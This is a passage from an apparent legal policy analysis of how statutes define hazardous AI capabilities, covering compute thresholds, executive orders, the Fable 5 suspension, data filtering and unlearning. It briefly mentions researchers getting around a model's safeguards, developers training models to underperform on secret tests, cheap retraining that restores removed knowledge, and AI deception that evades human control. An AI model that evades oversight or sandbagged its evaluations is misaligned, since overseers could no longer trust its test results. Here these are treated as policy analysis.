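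The enacted laws are less clear about this case. The rule on acting without meaningful human oversight would not help much, because the biologist may supervise the agent closely, and renting premises is not murder or assault. A prosecutor could argue that managing a complex laboratory project is "expert-level assistance" in creating a weapon. But the agent's help might not count if the phrase refers only to expertise in weapons, which seems the better reading for the bookkeeper's case. A legislature could resolve this conflict by counting substantial work on a weapon project separately from expert advice about weapons.

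The biologist could still disguise the project by telling the agent that the laboratory belongs to a vaccine company, or by dividing the tasks between several accounts and models. The agent's work would then look the same as its work for a real vaccine company. Any agent able to run a small biotechnology company could do this work, so a definition that covered this ability would classify every such agent as hazardous. The developer could comply only by making the agent worse at running companies or by restricting who could use it.

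The definition of capability should probably not try to cover all the help a model gives to a harmful project disguised as ordinary work. That help is real, but a developer testing a model before release cannot distinguish it from help with useful work. Checks at the time of use are more likely to catch it, for example when a supplier asks who is buying the equipment or a developer notices that several accounts are working on one suspicious project.

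### Whether the user's aim should matter

The case changes if the biologist tells the agent what the laboratory is for, even though the tasks stay the same. *Taamneh* supports this distinction. The U.S. Supreme Court described knowledge and assistance as working together, so the less help a defendant gives, the more culpable its state of mind must be for a court to hold it liable, and direct and extraordinary help makes culpability easier to infer.

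*Halberstam v. Welch*, the leading case that the Court relied on, involved office work. Linda Hamilton kept the books for her partner, a burglar, and helped to turn what he stole into money. She was not present when he killed a man during a burglary. She was still liable for the death, because her help was so deliberate and regular that it supported every burglary, and violence was a foreseeable result. An innocent accountant could have done some of the same bookkeeping without liability.

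Recent lawsuits against OpenAI show why knowledge is likely to be disputed. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families of seven victims sued the company in April for aiding and abetting and for failing to notify the police. Thirty more complaints followed in September. One of the April suits claims that the shooter's account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). If that is true, these families, unlike the family in *Taamneh*, have some evidence that the company had a warning about this particular user.

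A suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University concerns advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT told him when and where he would find the most victims and gave him information about guns and ammunition. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Neither case would fall under SB 53's weapons provision, which does not cover guns, but a similar dispute could follow a chemical attack.

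The definition of a capability cannot depend on whether the developer knows a user's aim, because there are no users before release. Such knowledge could still limit an exclusion for productivity gains. Direct help with a weapon, such as instructions for making it, would count regardless of what the developer knew. Ordinary help, such as bookkeeping or email, would count only if the developer knew that it served a weapon project and continued to provide it. The exclusion would then protect the payroll firm's developer, but not a developer that kept running an agent for a known terrorist group.

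The rule would need to specify whose knowledge counts. If a user describes the plan only to the model, the developer may store the conversation without any employee reading it. Treating everything users type as the developer's knowledge would make the company responsible for billions of messages, but counting only what employees have read would reward it for not looking. A reasonable compromise is to count what employees knew, what the company's monitoring flagged, and what reasonable monitoring would have found. Even this rule would rarely cover developers of open-weight models, who usually cannot see what people do with their copies.

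## Definitions by training compute and by test performance

A developer cannot know before training whether a model will give direct help with a weapon, or how much it will add to what people can already do. Even after training, the evidence may be weak, as the uplift trials showed. But developers need to know early whether a law covers them, so drafters use a stand-in for danger that is easier to measure. Most use the amount of computing used in training, often together with a monetary threshold, and some use performance on a test.

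### Compute, cost and revenue

Training compute is a popular measure because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models and developers can estimate the figure in advance. For a language model, a common approximation of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold in the EU's AI Act but below the one in the US laws.

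| Instrument | Training compute | Money test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | More than 10^26 operations | Computing cost above $100 million | A model that passes both tests is a covered model |
| SB 53; RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | The compute test identifies frontier models, and the revenue test identifies large developers |
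| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities |

A model that passes the EU threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's broad category of large-scale harm. Its provider must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of business users. California's SB 53 has no such flexibility. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what the model can do.

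Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's compute test was that the bill would cover far more than frontier models as computing got cheaper. The bill's cost test addressed this problem. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million one year and half as much a few years later, a developer would then have to use more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered its model. The cost test would have raised the compute threshold without anyone amending the law.

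The revenue test in SB 53 applies to the company, not the model. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world. It would still have the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer.

All these tests spare small firms. A company that builds payroll software on somebody else's model does no training on that scale, so it has no duties as a developer. But the tests don't distinguish payroll from weapon instructions, because training compute is measured for the whole model. A developer that removed every virology paper from its training data would still have a frontier model under SB 53, and the payroll firm would still be using one. If a government can order the developer to withdraw the model, the payroll firm could lose access to it.

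### What a count of training operations misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models become especially dangerous at 10^26 operations. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. That made sense as long as a model's capability depended mainly on training compute.

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before it answers. Other leading developers soon copied the approach. These models do better on many tasks when they work on a problem for longer, but a count of training operations leaves out the computing done while the model is in use. A model with 30 billion parameters needs roughly 60 billion operations for each token it writes. If it writes a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, it uses about a thousand times as much computing,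 but its training compute stays the same.

OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that did better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They ask whether a system with hundreds of such small models working in parallel is any less dangerous than one large model.

Developers can also make a small model capable through distillation, or training it on the output of a larger one. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters generates five trillion tokens, and its developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on them. By the approximation above, training the small model takes 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the US threshold, although it may gain much of the larger model's ability.

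But the large model needed another 10^25 operations to generate those tokens. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts computing used to generate training data, so the small model would narrowly exceed the EU threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, but does not mention generated data. The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act addressed distillation more directly. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

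Better training methods have a similar effect. If efficiency tripled every year, a level of ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU threshold. A developer could then release a model as capable as today's frontier models that none of the compute tests would cover.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other things that a statute would have to settle:

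- whether computing counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point;
- whether a failed experiment counts if it added nothing to the model's abilities;
- what counts as training if a model keeps learning after its release;
- whether the law covers a model below the threshold if a covered model invented the design that made it so efficient.

These questions can be answered, but states could answer them differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another. Developers would also have a reason to choose whatever accounting kept their models just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit their training to catch them.

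These gaps matter less for the largest new models, which will probably exceed any threshold that legislators choose now. But so will many models well behind the frontier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that these would take up the time of regulators who have little technical expertise to spare. An out-of-date threshold can therefore cover large, mediocre models while missing small, excellent ones.

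### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies instead of models. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on computing alone.

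US law already regulates many banks and insurers this way. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines change little after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. They also expect that legislators would need to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

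A company-based law would also cover dangers that don't come from the features of any one model, such as a foreign government stealing a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Small models like o1-mini would be covered too, because the law would apply to all of a large developer's work.

The proposal works well for deciding whom the law covers, and nobody has to define a hazardous capability to apply it. It covers even more ordinary work, since a covered company's translation tool counts as well as its frontier model, but that is acceptable if the duties concern the company's own procedures. The main weakness is that it misses small companies with dangerous models, such as a biology start-up that spends $50 million a year, or a firm that distils somebody else's model. The proposal also needs a definition of which research counts. Part of the test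 in the sample text is whether the developer aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is much vaguer than a number of operations.

SB 53 already combines the two approaches by testing both compute and revenue to define large developers. This excludes a big company that does no frontier training, but the gaps in the compute count remain.

### The "dual-use foundation model"

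President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, tried to describe the dangerous performance itself. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model that:

- learns from broad data;
- generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels;
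- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- is applicable in a wide range of contexts;
- shows, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such performance: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

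Almost every large language model is trained on broad data using self-supervision and is widely applicable, so these elements of the definition mainly exclude specialised tools. That is a mistake when the specialised tool is dangerous. For example, the definition excludes a program that only designs proteins, because it is not applicable in a wide range of contexts, even if someone can use it to design a toxin.

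The parameter count is easy to check but has little to do with danger. The distilled model with 30 billion parameters would meet the threshold, but an equally capable model with eight billion would not. The threshold is also imprecise, since "tens of billions" could start at 10 or at 20. The order has no rule for counting parameters in models that use only some of them for each token, although "contains" suggests that all of them count.

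The order therefore separated dangerous models from ordinary ones almost entirely by their performance at risky tasks. It set no level for "high" performance, and it introduced its examples with "such as", so other tasks could count. Threats to "national economic security" might include large-scale fraud or an attack on a stock exchange. The weapons example was a kind of uplift test, but it had no stated baseline and covered only non-experts. A model that greatly helped professional biologists but did nothing for beginners could have qualified only under the definition's general wording.

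Whether a model can be "easily modified" depends partly on who is modifying it. Anyone can try to modify an open-weight model, but usually only the developer can modify a closed one, unless someone steals the weights. It also depends on the change. Removing a model's refusals is surely easy, since it may take only a few hours of further training. Teaching it virology probably isn't, because that may take a rare dataset and a team of specialists. The order didn't say how much money, time or skill a modification could require and still count as easy. Developers could have tested their models against a limit such as "for less than $100,000 of computing and without specialist data".

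A model could also meet the definition even if its developer added safeguards meant to stop people from using the dangerous abilities. This is a sensible precaution, like SB 1047's paragraph on modification by experts. But it means that a developer could not leave the category by making its product safer, and that a payroll assistant that refuses every question about weapons has the same status as the unrestricted model underneath it.

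The definition was very broad, but the order mostly used it to decide which developers had to report to the government on their training, security and test results. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, that duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Developers could check those thresholds without arguing about what "high levels of performance" meant. The lower threshold for biological data also covered some of the specialised tools that the definition left out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

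### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 relies on test performance alone. He signed it on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models meet that threshold.

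The designation supports a voluntary arrangement in which developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

This definition is much narrower than the one in Biden's order. A model that could design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Skill at finding software flaws is also useful to the people who repair them, and the order containing this definition directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

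### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government restricted a model by other means. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

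Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the most likely basis was export control law, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

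The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein, and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, and that the technique it knew of was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A security researcher quoted in R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* likewise said the Amazon team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

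Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government restricted Fable 5 for something that anyone could do with competitors' models. Acme would make the same argument about Zenith. In both cases, the argument shows that the models should be treated equally, but not that they are all safe.

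The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Ordinary users first lost the model completely and then got a more restrictive one, because the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic also proposed a scale for scoring methods of getting around safeguards, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how far a method takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. "Existing tools" include other AI models, so the baseline will rise as those models improve. Still, a published scale of this kind would have let both sides debate specific criteria as well as the words "cyber weapon".

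A legislature achieves little with a narrow definition if officials can use a wider power instead, as this episode shows. The NSA's designation played no known part in the suspension. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticizes the administration, describes this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that companies can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. That seems right, at least for a company whose income depends on releasing its next model on time.

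### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). A White House official told CBS News that a meeting with industry would follow on 4 August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition from the left and the right was also calling for publication. The administration had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the public did not know, among other things, which models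 it covers.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid designation. Published questions might also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA fears most, or flaws that nobody has fixed yet. And a classified threshold is easier to update as models improve than a number in a statute.

But developers need to know roughly what the government is looking for. hightechir points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that, under this system, a company must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The constitutional rule against making people guess at a law's meaning probably does not apply to a voluntary scheme without penalties, but the reason for the rule still applies if a designation can delay a release in practice.

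This secrecy could harm developers of open-weight models the most. They need to know the threshold before release because they cannot withdraw a model afterward the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Yet Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) instead criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide who meets it. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluations, because these centres have secure facilities and no financial stake in the result. It also proposes that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Outside checks would help catch mistakes, but a developer still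 wouldn't know what the threshold was.

A better compromise is to publish the standard but classify the test questions. For example, the government could announce that it designates any model that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended software without human help. It could then give each developer a written result with reasons, and let the developer appeal to a court that can see the classified evidence. Publishing the standard would tell attackers very little, since they already know such an ability is valuable.

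### Narrow and broad triggers

A broad trigger such as training compute can cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A narrow trigger such as a score on a hacking benchmark exempts most models but misses every danger other than hacking. A broad trigger is acceptable for light duties such as publishing a safety plan, but not for requiring every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to delay its releases.

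A law can use a compute threshold first and capability tests second. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's frontier AI working group that compute thresholds are an excellent initial filter and that capability evaluations are a particularly promising complement. Suppose 40 models exceed a compute threshold, and tests then show that five of them give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks. The law could require developers to test all 40 models and report the results, but require stronger safeguards or an outside review before release only for the five.

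Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law that applies only to models with dangerous properties rewards developers for not looking for those properties. Basing the duty to test on compute or spending also addresses this problem, because a developer cannot avoid the duty by remaining ignorant. The developer can still test badly, so the law would need standards for the tests or an outside evaluator.

The sequence would miss small models that never reach the compute threshold, including distilled ones. The EU's power to designate a model below the threshold is a sensible remedy, provided the criteria are public. A regulator could then act on a small model after seeing its test results, without requiring every small developer to run the same tests.

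Delaying the five dangerous models would also delay the ordinary work they could do. A more precise rule would let developers release the models if they blocked the dangerous abilities. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5, but its filters blocked many harmless requests even before the government intervened.

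## Whether dangerous skills can be separated from useful ones

A law that lets developers release a model once they have blocked its dangerous abilities assumes that they can do so without ruining the useful ones. This assumption is more realistic in biology, where much of the danger comes from specialised knowledge that few users need, than in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders rely on the same skills and a fraudulent email can be word for word the same as an honest one.

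### Removing knowledge after training

Researchers can try to make a trained model forget a subject, a process called unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shared test for unlearning, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to write. Questions about actual weapons could have helped attackers, so the benchmark covers related knowledge instead. In biology, a recipe for smallpox would be too dangerous to include and the function of mitochondria is harmless, so the questions cover topics in between, such as methods for reconstructing viruses. A model that does badly on these questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

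Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method that retrains the model so that its internal calculations move away from their usual pattern on hazardous text but stay close to it on harmless text. The retrained model did much worse on the benchmark but kept most of its general ability.

Later research found weaknesses in both the benchmark and unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They also tested a safeguard related to unlearning, which scrambles a finished model's handling of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company adapting such a model for its own business could remove the safeguard by accident.

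### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the subject. O'Brien and colleagues listed 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main training data. In less strict versions, they used a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged, and kept them. Even the version that needed the most computation added less than 1 per cent to the total for training.

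Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous passage (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and checked whether the models still learned biology.

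Other experiments in 2026 changed the training itself or turned to specialised models:

- Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, directed what a model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate module that the developer can switch off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had earlier tried to confine biology knowledge to removable parameters.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and then used some of it in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting that text.
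- Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text.

| Material removed | Largest model | Effect on that subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents related to biological threats (2025) | 6.9 billion parameters | Harder version of the WMDP biology questions: 43.0% to 35.4% | Average of four general tests: 56.1% to 55.5% |
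| Documents on weapons of mass destruction (2025) | Not given | WMDP questions: 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant drop |
| Medical words and phrases (January 2026) | 1.8 billion | Near chance on two medical exams | Slightly worse at biology, no noticeable change elsewhere |
| Modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language (July 2026) | 5 billion | Close to a model that never saw the subject | Close to a model trained on everything |
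| Viral proteins (October 2026) | 3 billion | Predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins became clearly worse | Almost no change on non-viral proteins |
| Medical text, with reverse training (November 2026) | 1 billion | Error on medical questions rose by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone | Error on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 |

Guessing scores 25 per cent, and filtering removed about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing in O'Brien and colleagues' study and a third in Chen and colleagues'. When O'Brien and colleagues made their model judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, its score fell to the level of guessing. All these tests measure knowledge or prediction, not whether someone could make a weapon, and the models are far smaller than frontier models. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and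 colleagues all found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

### What else the filters remove

Filtering a model's training data can make the model worse in a small field while barely changing its average score on general tests. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small. A model trained without the flagged documents may do worse at answering a paediatrician's questions.

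The unintended damage from removing a dangerous skill usually falls on neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly strict weapons filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology. Glarou and Jaggi's method roughly tripled the effect of filtering on medicine while increasing the damage to biology by only about a third, so the trade-off can improve. But Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially.

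Legislators would like the filter to be narrow, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering is more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Even filtering out a broad category can fail to remove the intended skill. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data, but the models mostly lost accuracy in predicting mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. They predicted mutations in the influenza family almost as well as before. A legislator worried about pandemics would probably have wanted the larger loss to be in influenza.

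Chen and colleagues gave a large model a written description of harmful content and asked it to identify matching documents. This was the most accurate of their methods on artificial test documents. But when they added it to the filter for real training data, the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. A classifier trained on labelled examples worked better alone. They suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. A statute is also a written description, so regulators should probably publish worked examples with it.

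### How long the separation lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on the material left out of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance on viral proteins for between $47 and $79 of computing time. They estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining this text may be the main obstacle, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce. This argument is weaker for protein models, because the missing sequences are in public databases.

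Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed 20 times as much medical text as a model protected only by data filtering before it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. This was still only about 2 million tokens, or roughly 0.01 per cent of the amount it was trained on, so their method slows tampering without making it impractical.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them. This matters because the uplift trials suggest that much of a model's help to novices comes from selecting and explaining public information.

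### Finding software flaws

In cybersecurity, there is less specialised knowledge to remove. Suppose a payroll program reserves space for a 50-letter name but accepts longer ones, which overwrite other parts of the computer's memory. To find this flaw, a person or a model has to read the code and notice what its author overlooked. This work is the same for a defender, who then limits the length of the name, and for an attacker, who uses the flaw to take over the computer. Defenders may also write the attack to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a repair works.

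Li and colleagues tried to limit their questions to mainly offensive knowledge, but they warned that making a model unlearn it might harm defenders as much as attackers. Both rely on understanding code, as every programmer does. Making a model unable to notice the payroll flaw would also have made it worse at writing payroll software.

Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on security research papers and left knowledge of ordinary code in the rest of the model. Switching the module off made the model worse at predicting security papers, but they did not test whether the model could still find flaws in programs. Their result therefore does not show that dangerous cybersecurity skills can be separated from useful coding skills.

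Improving defence may sometimes work better than restricting attack. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, but Anderljung and Hazell point out that defenders could in principle find and fix every flaw, if flawless code is possible. Giving defenders early access to the skill is therefore valuable, and a rule that withheld it from everyone would prevent this.

### Filtering requests and checking users

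If developers cannot separate dangerous skills from useful ones, they can try to identify dangerous requests instead. A filter checks the user's request, the model's answer, or both, and can then refuse the request, record it for review or pass it to a less capable model. Anthropic's Fable 5 sent some requests to a weaker model, which is less disruptive than refusing them.

Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio can be used to compare refusing suspicious requests with sending them to a weaker model. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of attackers' requests and 2 per cent of everyone else's. Refusing them all gives a ratio of 90 divided by 2, or 45. If a weaker model answers them instead, and gives honest users half the value they would have had and attackers nothing useful, the ratio doubles to 90 because the loss to honest users falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

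An average rate of wrongly blocked requests hides which users are affected most. Someone running a payroll will rarely trigger a cybersecurity filter, but a hospital's security engineer may trigger it all day, and the weaker model lacks the skill the engineer needs. Any published rate should therefore include a separate figure for security professionals. Otherwise a developer could report a low overall rate even if its filter blocked most defensive work.

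Real classifiers can be much less accurate than the one in the example. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI detector that caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written text, a ratio of about 3. They doubt that the tool was targeted enough even for labelling content, which does less damage than refusing a request. Users can also split harmful work into requests that each look innocent.

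The remaining option is to give different users different access. Li and colleagues proposed giving the public a model with the hazardous knowledge removed, and giving the original to approved security professionals and virologists. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 and the early access for "trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409 follow the same approach.

A programme that limits a model to verified users protects useful work only if the right people can join. A large bank can easily prove who it is and why it needs the model, but a volunteer who maintains software used by thousands of companies may have no employer to vouch for the work, even though a flaw in that software could affect them all. Verification also has to continue after admission, because an attacker could steal an approved account. These checks don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

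Roland and colleagues' modules could reduce the computing needed for verified access by letting a developer train a model once and serve several versions of it. In their test with five versions, training a separate filtered model for each took five times as much computing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everyone a filtered model but letting only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge. Both ideas fit virology better than hacking, because they depend on having distinct knowledge to withhold.

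### Phishing and the missing context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers usually cannot prevent misuse by changing the model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might say that a project is due today and ask the reader to open an attachment. An honest colleague could send the same words. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so developers could prevent it from writing phishing emails only by blocking all email writing.

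They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For email, that means scanners and lists of malicious websites. Such defences can be very effective. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in blocking it.

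Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think it is reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because honest users would lose much less than if it blocked all emails. This concession weakens the general argument, because a developer does not need to identify misuse perfectly if blocking prevents little enough legitimate use.

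Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replied that safety measures sometimes make sense in the model and sometimes in the product or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. The biology experiments support this view, because a model that never learned some specialised virology is less able to explain it, whatever reason the user gives. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about ordinary laboratory skills, which no filter can remove without also harming legitimate research.

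Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to choose between these approaches. They describe misuse as a chain in which a person acquires the means to do harm, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Measures later in the chain can usually be more accurate because more facts are known by then. For example, an email provider can inspect the attachment, and a developer reviewing an account can look for a pattern across hundreds of requests.

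Measures taken after a model has designed a chemical weapon may come too late. For a program that designs new drugs, Anderljung and Hazell therefore suggest blocking molecules above a certain toxicity and creating an approval process for researchers who need them, for example to develop antidotes. For phishing, they accept that the model cannot reliably distinguish a fraudulent message from a marketing email, so they suggest that developers keep records and investigate users who repeatedly produce suspicious text.

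### What drafters can require in each field

In biology, a statute can reasonably treat some knowledge as hazardous, such as how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. It should also name the neighbouring subjects that developers must preserve, such as medicine and general virology, and require tests of both. Otherwise a developer could comply by using a filter that harms ordinary research, and no one would have to measure the damage. The law should also cover specialised biological models, because they are often open-weight and, in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, restoring the lost ability took few resources.

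Developers filter data before training, so a developer that discovers a hazardous ability afterwards may have to retrain the whole model. A duty to consider filtering should therefore apply when the developer plans the model. For an open-weight model, the law could also require a test of how much it costs to restore the missing knowledge, using a stated budget and the kind of text an attacker could plausibly get.

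Regulators would need more information than developers now publish. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how they judged the result. A law could require these details without requiring anyone to publish the dangerous text.

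In cybersecurity, a definition that includes finding flaws will also cover defensive work, however carefully legislators word it. The law should therefore address who can access the skill and how its use is monitored, rather than require developers to remove it. It could require developers of the most capable models to offer verified access on published criteria, decide applications within a fixed time, let rejected defenders appeal, and report how often their filters block legitimate security work.

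The legal definition of hazardous capability should exclude the ability to write persuasive messages, even though it can be used for phishing and similar fraud. Almost every language model has that ability, and businesses use it constantly. Duties to scan attachments, block malicious websites and investigate suspicious accounts would address more of the fraud without restricting ordinary email.

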